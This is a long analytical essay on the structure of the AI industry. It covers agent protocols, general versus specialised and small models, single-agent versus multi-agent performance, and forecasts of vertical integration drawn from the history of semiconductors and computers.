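Two protocols standardise many of these connections. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP supplies a list with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the format of its inputs. Any compatible agent can read the list and call the tools. Connecting 5 agent products to 20 tools could take 100 separate connectors without a standard, but only 25 with a shared one, because each product and each tool then needs a single connector.

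Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for connecting agents, in April 2025. An agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task and receive messages and finished work without information about which model or tools it uses. Lin and colleagues compare MCP to the connection between a computer and its devices, and A2A to a network between computers.

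Both protocols specify the form of a message better than its meaning. A calendar tool may accept a date in the right format even if the agent has misunderstood which meeting to move. The agent still has to interpret the description, and a different model may interpret it differently.

### Functions that moved in and out

In ChatGPT's voice feature, speech recognition and speech generation moved from separate models into the main one. The feature first used three models in sequence: one transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another model read the reply aloud. The middle model received only the transcript, which left out the speaker's tone, and replies took 5.4 seconds on average with GPT-4. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single network that could take in and produce speech, and reported an average response time of 0.32 seconds.

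Developers have also built reasoning and tool use into the model itself. In 2022, users got better answers by telling a model to think step by step. From late 2024, developers trained models to do this without that instruction. Early agents needed elaborate prompts and custom software to turn a model's text into a usable command, whereas developers now train models to write tool requests directly.

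Other functions moved out of the model. Models often do long calculations by writing a program and running it, and they look up recent facts instead of relying on what they learned in training. Harnesses store long-term memories in files. They also enforce some limits on what an agent may do, since a rule in ordinary software can block an action even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

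Functions seem to move into the model when they depend on the meaning of everything else in the task, as tone of voice does. They tend to move out of the model when a program can do them exactly or when somebody needs a guarantee. New models keep changing this division, so a count of the components in a 2026 product may soon be out of date.

### General and specialised models

Medicine offers some of the best comparisons of general and specialised models. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compares medical models with the general models they were built from, which makes it a fairly clean test of extra medical training. On multiple-choice questions about scientific articles, only one pair of models differed significantly.

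*LiveMedBench* (2026) tests 38 models and finds that general models consistently beat medical ones. GPT-5.2 came first with only 39.2 per cent. But the leading general models were probably much larger, so their lead partly reflects size. A medical model with 27 billion weights scored 5.9 per cent, close to the 6.4 per cent that Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored.

A specialised product did better in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 149 American physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool. The physicians didn't know which system had written each answer. The score below is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

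| System | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, and about half the physicians had accounts with it. Its lead was smaller among physicians without accounts, and it fell to 14.1 points on questions from an outside benchmark. Feng and colleagues attribute the lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. Their test compared finished products, so it doesn't show whether the lead came from a specially trained model, better sources or the software around the model.

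Specialist models may be most useful for data that general models handle badly. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined general language models with medical models built for particular kinds of data. The combination performed better on three clinical tasks than either type alone.

### Small models inside agents

An agent makes many requests to a model, most of them simple. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, therefore argue that small models should handle most requests. They call a model small if it runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant roughly under 10 billion weights. They estimate that small models could reliably handle 60 per cent of the requests in the agent MetaGPT, 40 per cent in Open Operator and 70 per cent in Cradle.

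If all requests cost the same and a small model costs a twentieth as much as a large one, moving 60 per cent of requests to the small model would cut the bill by 57 per cent. But Belcak and colleagues estimated the percentages from what each agent does and didn't test the replacements. They also concede that a provider serving many customers with one large model may keep its machines busier, which would offset some of the savings.

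Later experiments support the argument for giving small models narrow jobs. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, tested agents on everyday tasks across phone-style apps. No model with fewer than 5 billion weights completed more than 5.9 per cent of the tasks when it ran the whole agent. They then had a large model write a program for each task without access to the user's data. The program could use a small model on the user's device to answer narrow questions, such as which of several messages mentioned a price.

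Adding the small model raised the success rate by between 2.2 and 14.9 percentage points, compared with programs that couldn't ask such questions. The largest gain was from 45.8 to 60.7 per cent. A model with 2 billion weights did about as well in this role as one with 9 billion. However, the large model succeeded 81 per cent of the time when it could read the data and direct every step itself, so dividing the work protected the user's privacy but lowered performance considerably.

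A better harness can close more of the gap between small and large models. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three small models with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on seven routine business tasks. They had Gemini analyse the small models' failures and rewrite their instructions, tools and checks. The average score of the best small model, Gemma 4, rose from 31.4 to 80.2 per cent. Gemini scored 89.7 per cent with a generic harness, but cost $1.74 a task, compared with 7 cents for Gemma.

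The changes moved difficult work from the model to the software. On a budget-approval task, the new harness gave Gemma a fixed plan and fewer tools, and stopped it from sending the same message twice. Gemma's score rose from 75 to 98.3 per cent, slightly above Gemini's. This worked best when every task followed the same steps. In a separate test, more varied tasks reduced the average score from 89.1 to 68 per cent. The weakest of the three small models still averaged only 25 per cent with its new harness.

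The comparison somewhat favors the small models, because Gemini might also have improved with a harness written for it. The small models also needed a large one to design their software. Each needed different changes, since one struggled with editing files and another sometimes wrote its tool requests in the wrong format. A standard protocol therefore doesn't make models fully interchangeable. Similarly, a chip designer who moves to another foundry has to redo part of the design.

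Some companies use a large model to develop a product and a small one to run it. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a production system on which five ready-made small models performed worse than larger ones. One of them, Qwen3-8B, wrote faulty tool requests in 23 per cent of cases. The system's developers refined the product with a large model, because every change in the desired behaviour would have required retraining a small one. Once the behaviour was right, they trained small models on 11,600 examples from recorded work.

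### One agent or several

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tried four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the second, a lead agent assigned the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals. In the fourth, there was a lead agent, but the other agents could also communicate directly with each other. All the designs had the same tools and, on average, the same budget for reasoning.

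| Task | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

The table favours teams because it uses the best of the four designs for each task, chosen after the results were known. Averaged over all designs and tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents.

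Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before, and the teams wasted effort by giving separate agents jobs such as looking up a recipe, which a single agent can do in one step.

Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and hurt when it does better. The rule fits 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on two of the benchmarks. But the statistical effect behind it is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

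In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Their multi-agent team had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, another to use the database and a third to advise on policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. On average, it did worse by 28 percentage points. In the two cases where the rule clearly predicted a gain, it did worse by 13 and 22 points.

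Yang and Shi report a serious design fault in their team of agents. The planning agent never saw the exact specifications of the database tools. As a result, when it ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A repair raised that to 72 per cent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment. Their result is therefore better evidence of the damage a bad interface can do than of what well-designed teams can achieve.

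Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent has read and worked out, and M the message that one agent in a team passes to the next. The message comes from C, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If an agent reads a 20-page contract and passes on a one-paragraph summary, the next agent can't recover a clause that the summary left out.

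This assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered texts, where a team that filters the material may do better. Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require linking several facts, giving the single agent and the teams the same limits on reasoning tokens. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every limit except the lowest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning.

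Designs should be tested on equal budgets, but customers can choose to spend more. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team of agents beat a single agent by 90 per cent on its internal research tests, while using about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. That may be worth the extra spending for a valuable report, but not for a refund request. Teams look less promising for small models. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) studied models with fewer than 10 billion weights and found that a single agent with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams added overhead and helped little.

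### What a team of copies counts as

In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, the agents in a team ran the same model with different instructions. Such a team is a multi-agent system by their definition, because several agents exchange messages. But it is also a monolithic AI system, because it relies on one trained model for nearly everything it does. Assigning one copy to be an accountant and another a lawyer doesn't make them separately built components. As long as the copies follow a common plan, they also act as one unified agent. The gain of 81 per cent in financial analysis is therefore evidence for dividing up work, but it provides little evidence about whether specialised models will replace general ones.

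The answer also affects how far anyone can trust agents to check one another. Suppose three agents each give a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent and all wrong answers agree, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 per cent of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, it is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the two extra agents raise the cost without reducing errors. Copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. Feng and colleagues found a related problem when they asked AI models to judge the medical answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, although the physicians ranked them last.

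Using different models doesn't automatically solve this, because a weaker model can lower a team's performance by more than its independence raises it. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a lead agent scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while those without one scored 2 points higher.

A team of copies also depends on a single developer. If the developer changes the model, raises its price or withdraws it, this affects every agent at once. A customer can replace a tool connected through MCP and keep everything else, but replacing the model changes every agent, and the customer may also have to rewrite the agents' instructions.

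Small models trained on a large model's recorded work are harder to classify. They count as separate components because they have their own weights and a company can run them after the large model is gone. But they were trained to imitate the large model and may repeat its mistakes, so they are a poor choice for checking its work.

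## Where AI resembles the earlier industries and where it differs

Several writers have used the history of chips and computers to forecast the structure of the AI industry. Lin and colleagues compare a language model to a processor, and today's AI companies to the integrated chip makers that dominated before TSMC opened in 1987. They compare Nvidia to IBM in the mainframe era because Nvidia owns both the leading processors and the CUDA software.

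Lin and colleagues predict that the AI industry will split into three specialised layers. "Fabless" model companies would design models without owning the machines that run them. AI foundries, meaning chip manufacturers such as TSMC together with the large cloud companies, would make dedicated chips and supply the computing power for training. Gateways such as ChatGPT would control access to users. Lin and colleagues expect the foundries and gateways to earn most of the profit. They liken the gateways to Windows, which thirty major PC makers agreed in 1990 to install on their machines. The move to specialised layers took 40 years in semiconductors, and they think AI may need only a decade.

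The comparison starts from a doubtful description of today's AI industry. Nvidia has no chip factories, and OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computers, so the industry already has fabless chip designers and something close to fabless model companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have each become more vertically integrated by designing their own processors, which Lin and colleagues treat as an early sign of disaggregation. Those chips may still weaken Nvidia's hold on the chip layer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google own both leading models and the gateways to them, so the split between models and gateways has hardly begun.

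### Thompson's change of mind

Ben Thompson applied Christensen's theory to AI in Stratechery in 2024. He classed Google as integrated because it trained its own models on its own chips and put them into its own products, and Amazon as modular because it offered customers a choice of models. He placed Microsoft in between because it relied on OpenAI, and said Meta had integrated only its models and apps.

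Thompson thought integration was already helping Google. Its Gemini 1.5 model could take in two million tokens at once, which almost certainly required the model and infrastructure teams to work together. But he expected models to become so similar that developers would care no more about which one they used than about which processor. The winners would then be the companies with the widest reach in each layer. Google's integration would matter more if general AI turned out to need every possible gain in efficiency.

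By March 2026 Thompson had changed this forecast. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) argues that an agent works well only if its developer builds the model and the harness together, so profits will go to companies that build both, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI. The best evidence comes from Microsoft, which planned to make models interchangeable after OpenAI nearly collapsed in November 2023. Yet its new agent, Copilot Cowork, is essentially a business version of Anthropic's Claude Cowork and doesn't let customers swap the model.

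Thompson's other example is weaker. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 to little fanfare. In December the company's coding agent, Claude Code, suddenly began to complete tasks that took hours, and Thompson credits changes to the harness. But if the harness improved while the model stayed the same, the innovation was autonomous in Teece's sense, and an outside firm could in principle have made it. The blogger benn, in *Your agent will be your undoing*, argues that outsiders can do this because building an agent takes a computer and a few days, while building chips and models takes billions of dollars. benn also cites research from Meta in which changing the harness around a fixed model could produce a sixfold difference on a benchmark. That result shows that harnesses are valuable, but it doesn't show that the model's developer has to own them.

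### Five conditions, applied to AI

The passage of time explained the earlier changes less well than five other factors did: stable interfaces, performance beyond what customers need, competent suppliers, the pace of systemic innovation, and law. AI meets some of these conditions for disaggregation but not others, and which ones it meets often varies by layer.

The interface between agents and tools is becoming stable. The Model Context Protocol had more than 10,000 active public servers by the end of 2025, and Google has given its Agent2Agent protocol to the Linux Foundation, which no single AI company controls. But Lin and colleagues note that tool descriptions still lack common rules for versions and backward compatibility. The slow break-up of the computer industry after System/360 is evidence against their claim that disaggregation becomes "structurally inevitable" once such interfaces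 settle.

The interface between an AI model and an application is much less stable than the one between chip design and manufacturing. *Fabless Quantum Chip Design and Commercial Production* (2026) attributes the success of fabless chip companies to standardised models that turn physical complexity into something a designer can compute. Application developers have no equivalent of a foundry's process design kit for the next language model, so they have to test the language model itself.

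Whether AI performs better than customers need depends on what they use it for. Thompson thinks several early models were already more than good enough for recipes, basic medical advice or companionship, but not for long jobs that an agent must finish alone. In March 2026 Microsoft announced a plan that includes Copilot Cowork and costs $99 per user per month, twice the price of its previous top plan. The price reflects what Microsoft hopes businesses will pay, which is weaker evidence of demand than what they do pay. For routine office work, a small model with a well-designed harness can already come close to a large one at a fraction of the cost. The same industry could therefore have interchangeable models for simple tasks and tightly integrated products for difficult ones.

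AI has competent suppliers at nearly every stage. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes separate specialists in chip design, chip manufacture and server assembly, although only a few firms compete in each. A company can also buy access to a leading model. Apple buys access to Google's Gemini for its assistant, Siri, for about $1 billion a year by one estimate that Thompson quotes. The buyer still has to make the parts work together, and carmakers had a similar problem with modules. Thompson and Sharp (2026), in *The End of Jensen*, judge the new Siri more capable than the old one but much slower and more likely to fail at basic tasks.

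Systemic innovation is harder to judge because products change quickly and it is often unclear which stages had to change together. Helfat advises firms to stay integrated when technology changes often, as it does in AI, according to a summary by Tuck School of Business. But frequent change favours integration only if the stages must change at the same time, and some evidence suggests that models and chips need not. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip runs competitors' models well, and Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chip. Models appear to need closer coordination with their harnesses than with their chips, which fits Microsoft's decision about Copilot Cowork.

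So far, law has affected where companies can build more than which layers they can own. Texas, which had more than a quarter of the US data-centre capacity planned for 2030, stopped granting new permits in September 2026 and in November elected a governor who had promised a moratorium on construction. Thompson and Sharp expect such limits to help the largest cloud companies, which can rebuild their existing sites, and to hurt smaller ones that need new permits. Laboratories would find it harder to build their own data centres and so would keep renting from the cloud companies. Thompson and Sharp made this prediction right after an election, and Thompson admits that such opinions are easy to regret. If they are right, local planning decisions will make the data-centre layer more concentrated, even though they weren't meant as competition policy.

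American export controls also push China towards its own chip suppliers. China can't buy the most advanced chips, so Huawei connects 384 weaker ones into a single large computer that uses far more electricity than Nvidia's equivalent. China can accept this because it has plenty of power.

### Models that anyone can copy

Someone who steals a chip design still needs a factory to make the chip, but a model's weights are just a file. At one byte per weight, a model with 122 billion weights fills 122 gigabytes, which a fast office network can copy in under two minutes. Competitors can also train a model to imitate another model's answers. This method, called distillation, resembles how clone makers wrote programs that behaved like IBM's BIOS without copying its code.

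Ordinary software is just as easy to copy as a model, so AI differs from the PC industry in degree. A copied spreadsheet program ran on a machine its user already owned, while a large model needs expensive processors every time someone uses it. Copying therefore weakens the owner of the model more than the owner of the chips. This argument is the most persuasive part of Lin and colleagues' forecast that profits will move away from models. But a thief gets only the current model, so a laboratory that improves its models quickly can stay ahead of the copies.

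Laboratories usually protect their best models by keeping the weights on servers and selling only the outputs. Some processors, starting with Nvidia's H100, can also decrypt weights inside a protected area of the chip. The start-up Taalas goes further and builds a single model permanently into each chip. Lin and colleagues report that its chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second per user, roughly ten times as many as a graphics processor.

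The Taalas chip is an extreme case of integral design, because any change to the model requires a new chip. Leading models rarely stay in the lead for more than a few months, so most such chips would soon contain an outdated model. The chips make sense where an old model is good enough. In Christensen's theory, products become more modular once they exceed customers' needs, but here exceeding those needs could make the model and the hardware inseparable.

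### One training run for many markets

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that all of the company's AI assistants shared one OpenAI model, which Microsoft also sold to outside developers. This let the company spread the cost of training over these products and adapt its data centres to a single model.

Microprocessors also served many markets, and in the simulation by Malerba and colleagues, the markets outside computers helped push computer makers towards buying microprocessors. But each use still needed its own program. A general model can translate a letter, check a contract and write code with little more than new instructions, so its developer can enter a new market far more cheaply than Intel could.

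*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that an economy of many specialised firms could change suddenly into one with a few large firms active in many industries. This could happen if different markets come to value the same AI abilities and AI also makes it cheaper to run unrelated businesses together. The possibility is theoretical, with no direct evidence yet. The four earlier industries offer little guidance on it because their histories mainly concern the stages of making one kind of product, not the spread of one firm across unrelated markets.

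### AI that designs chips and software

Unlike the products of earlier industries, AI could design its own successors. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) predicts that AI will explore chip designs automatically and learn from measurements of chips in use. Cloud companies have those measurements because they run the chips. Chip companies have the design experience, but they need their own data centre, or a close partner with one, to get the measurements. The paper therefore predicts that the boundary between chip companies and cloud providers will "fully dissolve". Nvidia's investment in the cloud company CoreWeave fits this prediction, although two firms could also share measurements under a contract, as foundries and their customers already do.

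*Academia x Industry* (2026) is more optimistic about small participants and expects AI chip design to become a "democratized process" too large for any single institution. Cheaper design could bring in more designers. But they would all need a manufacturer, so TSMC might become more powerful as it gained customers.

AI has made it easier for small organisations to write their own software. Thompson's company has used it to make private tools for podcast production and calendar management. If many companies do the same, they will integrate software development, a stage they used to leave to suppliers. But Thompson is an enthusiast with a small staff, and a bank would also have to test, secure and maintain the software it wrote.

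All this could shorten the time between one industry structure and the next, but probably by less than Lin and colleagues suggest. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives a rough limit. If AI makes a share f of a process p times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f/p].

Compressing 40 years into ten requires a fourfold speedup (S = 4). Even if AI made some of the work instantaneous, that work would have to account for 75 per cent of the original 40 years. If AI made it ten times faster, the share would have to be about 83 per cent. But much of the delay in semiconductors came from raising money, building factories and finding customers, which AI can speed up less than design. Getting a permit for a data centre can also take just as long when AI has drawn the plans.

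### AI that lowers the cost of contracting

AI agents can search for suppliers, compare their offers, draft contracts and check deliveries. *The Likely Impact of AI on Vertical Integration* (2025), a blog post by a business historian, predicts with moderately high confidence that this will cause disaggregation in most industries. It makes exceptions for healthcare and defence, where responsibility is hard to hand over, and for AI infrastructure, where data and experience reinforce each other.

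The same post notes that the telegraph and telephone also made communication cheaper, but in Chandler's history they helped managers run enormous integrated firms. Cheaper communication lowers the costs of both buying from others and managing employees, so its effect on firms depends on which cost falls more. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce the costs of search and contracting, but also to cause congestion and make prices harder to compare. For instance, if every buyer's agent asked 1,000 suppliers for a quote, suppliers might stop answering.

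*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) tries to specify when markets of small specialists would win. It divides the cost of coordination into connecting suppliers, checking their work and enforcing general rules. A shared protocol keeps the cost of connecting suppliers low, so the outcome depends on the cost of checking. Dividing the work may be worthwhile if using four times as many suppliers only doubles that cost. But if every supplier's work can interfere with every other's, coordination becomes costly again, because going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the number of pairs from 6 to 120.

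Klein and Wieczorek predict that in a mature market, adding one more supplier will always cost about the same, and that the total cost of coordination per task will stay stable as the market grows. Both predictions are testable, but Klein and Wieczorek don't test them. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of market. They accept that AI could cut costs inside firms too, but argue that specialists can keep up with fast-changing knowledge more cheaply because they spread the cost of that work over many clients.

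### Whether AI makes firms smaller or larger

*Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) examines firms that sell AI products for a single field, such as law or accounting. Suppose a complete accounting product costs $100,000, while its parts cost $60,000 from separate suppliers and another $70,000 to connect. Customers will buy the complete product. But if a general agent can connect the parts for $10,000, customers will save $30,000 by buying them separately. Some investors therefore urge specialised firms to go "headless", which means giving up their own user interface and letting other companies' agents use their expertise.

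Hydari and Muzaffar think this is good advice for work that is easy to check, such as extracting figures from invoices, but dangerous where customers pay for someone to take responsibility. An audit needs evidence, review and the signature of a qualified accountant, and an agent can't assemble these at the last minute. Many firms do both kinds of work. A legal AI company might let any agent use its citation checker but keep control of the process that approves a document for court.

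An open protocol doesn't protect the specialist, because the company that runs the agent controls the relationship with the user and can build a competing feature or direct requests to another supplier. It may also learn which tools people need. Hydari and Muzaffar compare this with EMI, which invented the CT scanner but lost much of the business to GE and Siemens because they had better factories, sales networks and service for hospitals. For an AI specialist, the equivalent assets are evidence records, approval procedures and professional signatures.

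Customers also risk accumulating maintenance work. If an employee writes the company's expense policy into an agent's instructions, somebody has to find and change those instructions whenever the policy changes. Hydari and Muzaffar call this accumulated work "rule debt" and see preventing it as a service that integrated specialists can sell.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect powerful AI to produce larger and more centralised firms. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners can't gather all the local knowledge an economy depends on. A café manager, for example, may know the neighbourhood's tastes better than headquarters does. AI weakens this argument by recording such knowledge in a form that headquarters can copy and letting headquarters process much more of it.

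Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who each decide how much effort to invest before they know how they will share the profits. Each receives an average of what they would add in every order in which the three could join the business. Owning the café strengthens a manager's position, because the manager could earn something alone. Two numbers decide who should own it. The autonomy factor α is the share of the value of a manager's extra effort that the manager could obtain without headquarters. The coordination factor λ is how many times more valuable that effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if

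λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could obtain a fifth of the value on their own (α = 0.2), central ownership is better whenever coordination makes their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It can sometimes be better below that level too. But if managers cannot pass on their local knowledge, local ownership is better, because headquarters gains nothing from owning ovens it doesn't know how to use well.

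Headquarters must also be able to process the information. With N cafés, of which it can coordinate only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

For 100 cafés and the same α, the threshold is about 12 if headquarters can coordinate ten cafés and 1.2 if it can coordinate all 100. AI that increases K, the number of cafés headquarters can coordinate, therefore makes large chains more efficient.

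Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support this with the history of American retailing. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields chain used a computer system to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart used a satellite network to decide centrally what each store should stock. The four largest firms' share of retail sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. These trends began long before modern AI, and cheap imports and new roads could also have helped large chains. They also mostly show firms adding shops of the same kind rather than owning successive stages of production. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published discussion of the argument, Goldfarb accepts that it rightly highlights the possibility of centralisation.

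Both papers assume that ownership affects investment because contracts can't cover every future event, and both accept that AI will make much specialised knowledge easy to reproduce. They disagree about whether local or specialised owners would then still hold anything that can't be transferred. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that knowledge was the main obstacle to central control, so control can move to the centre along with the knowledge. Hydari and Muzaffar assume that responsibility stays with the local or specialised owner, because clients, courts and regulators want a particular person or firm to answer for the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) similarly argues that an ordinary comparison of transaction costs doesn't settle who must defend an AI-supported decision.

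Each side concedes part of the other's case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list professional licences and liability rules among the forces that could preserve local control. Hydari and Muzaffar accept that responsibility can move once outputs become standard and regulators adapt, as happened when software took over much of the document review in large lawsuits. A large AI company could also buy an accounting firm or hire its own licensed accountants, so work that needs a responsible professional won't necessarily go to an independent specialist. The dispute will be easier to judge if companies that run general agents start signing audits or accepting liability for legal advice.
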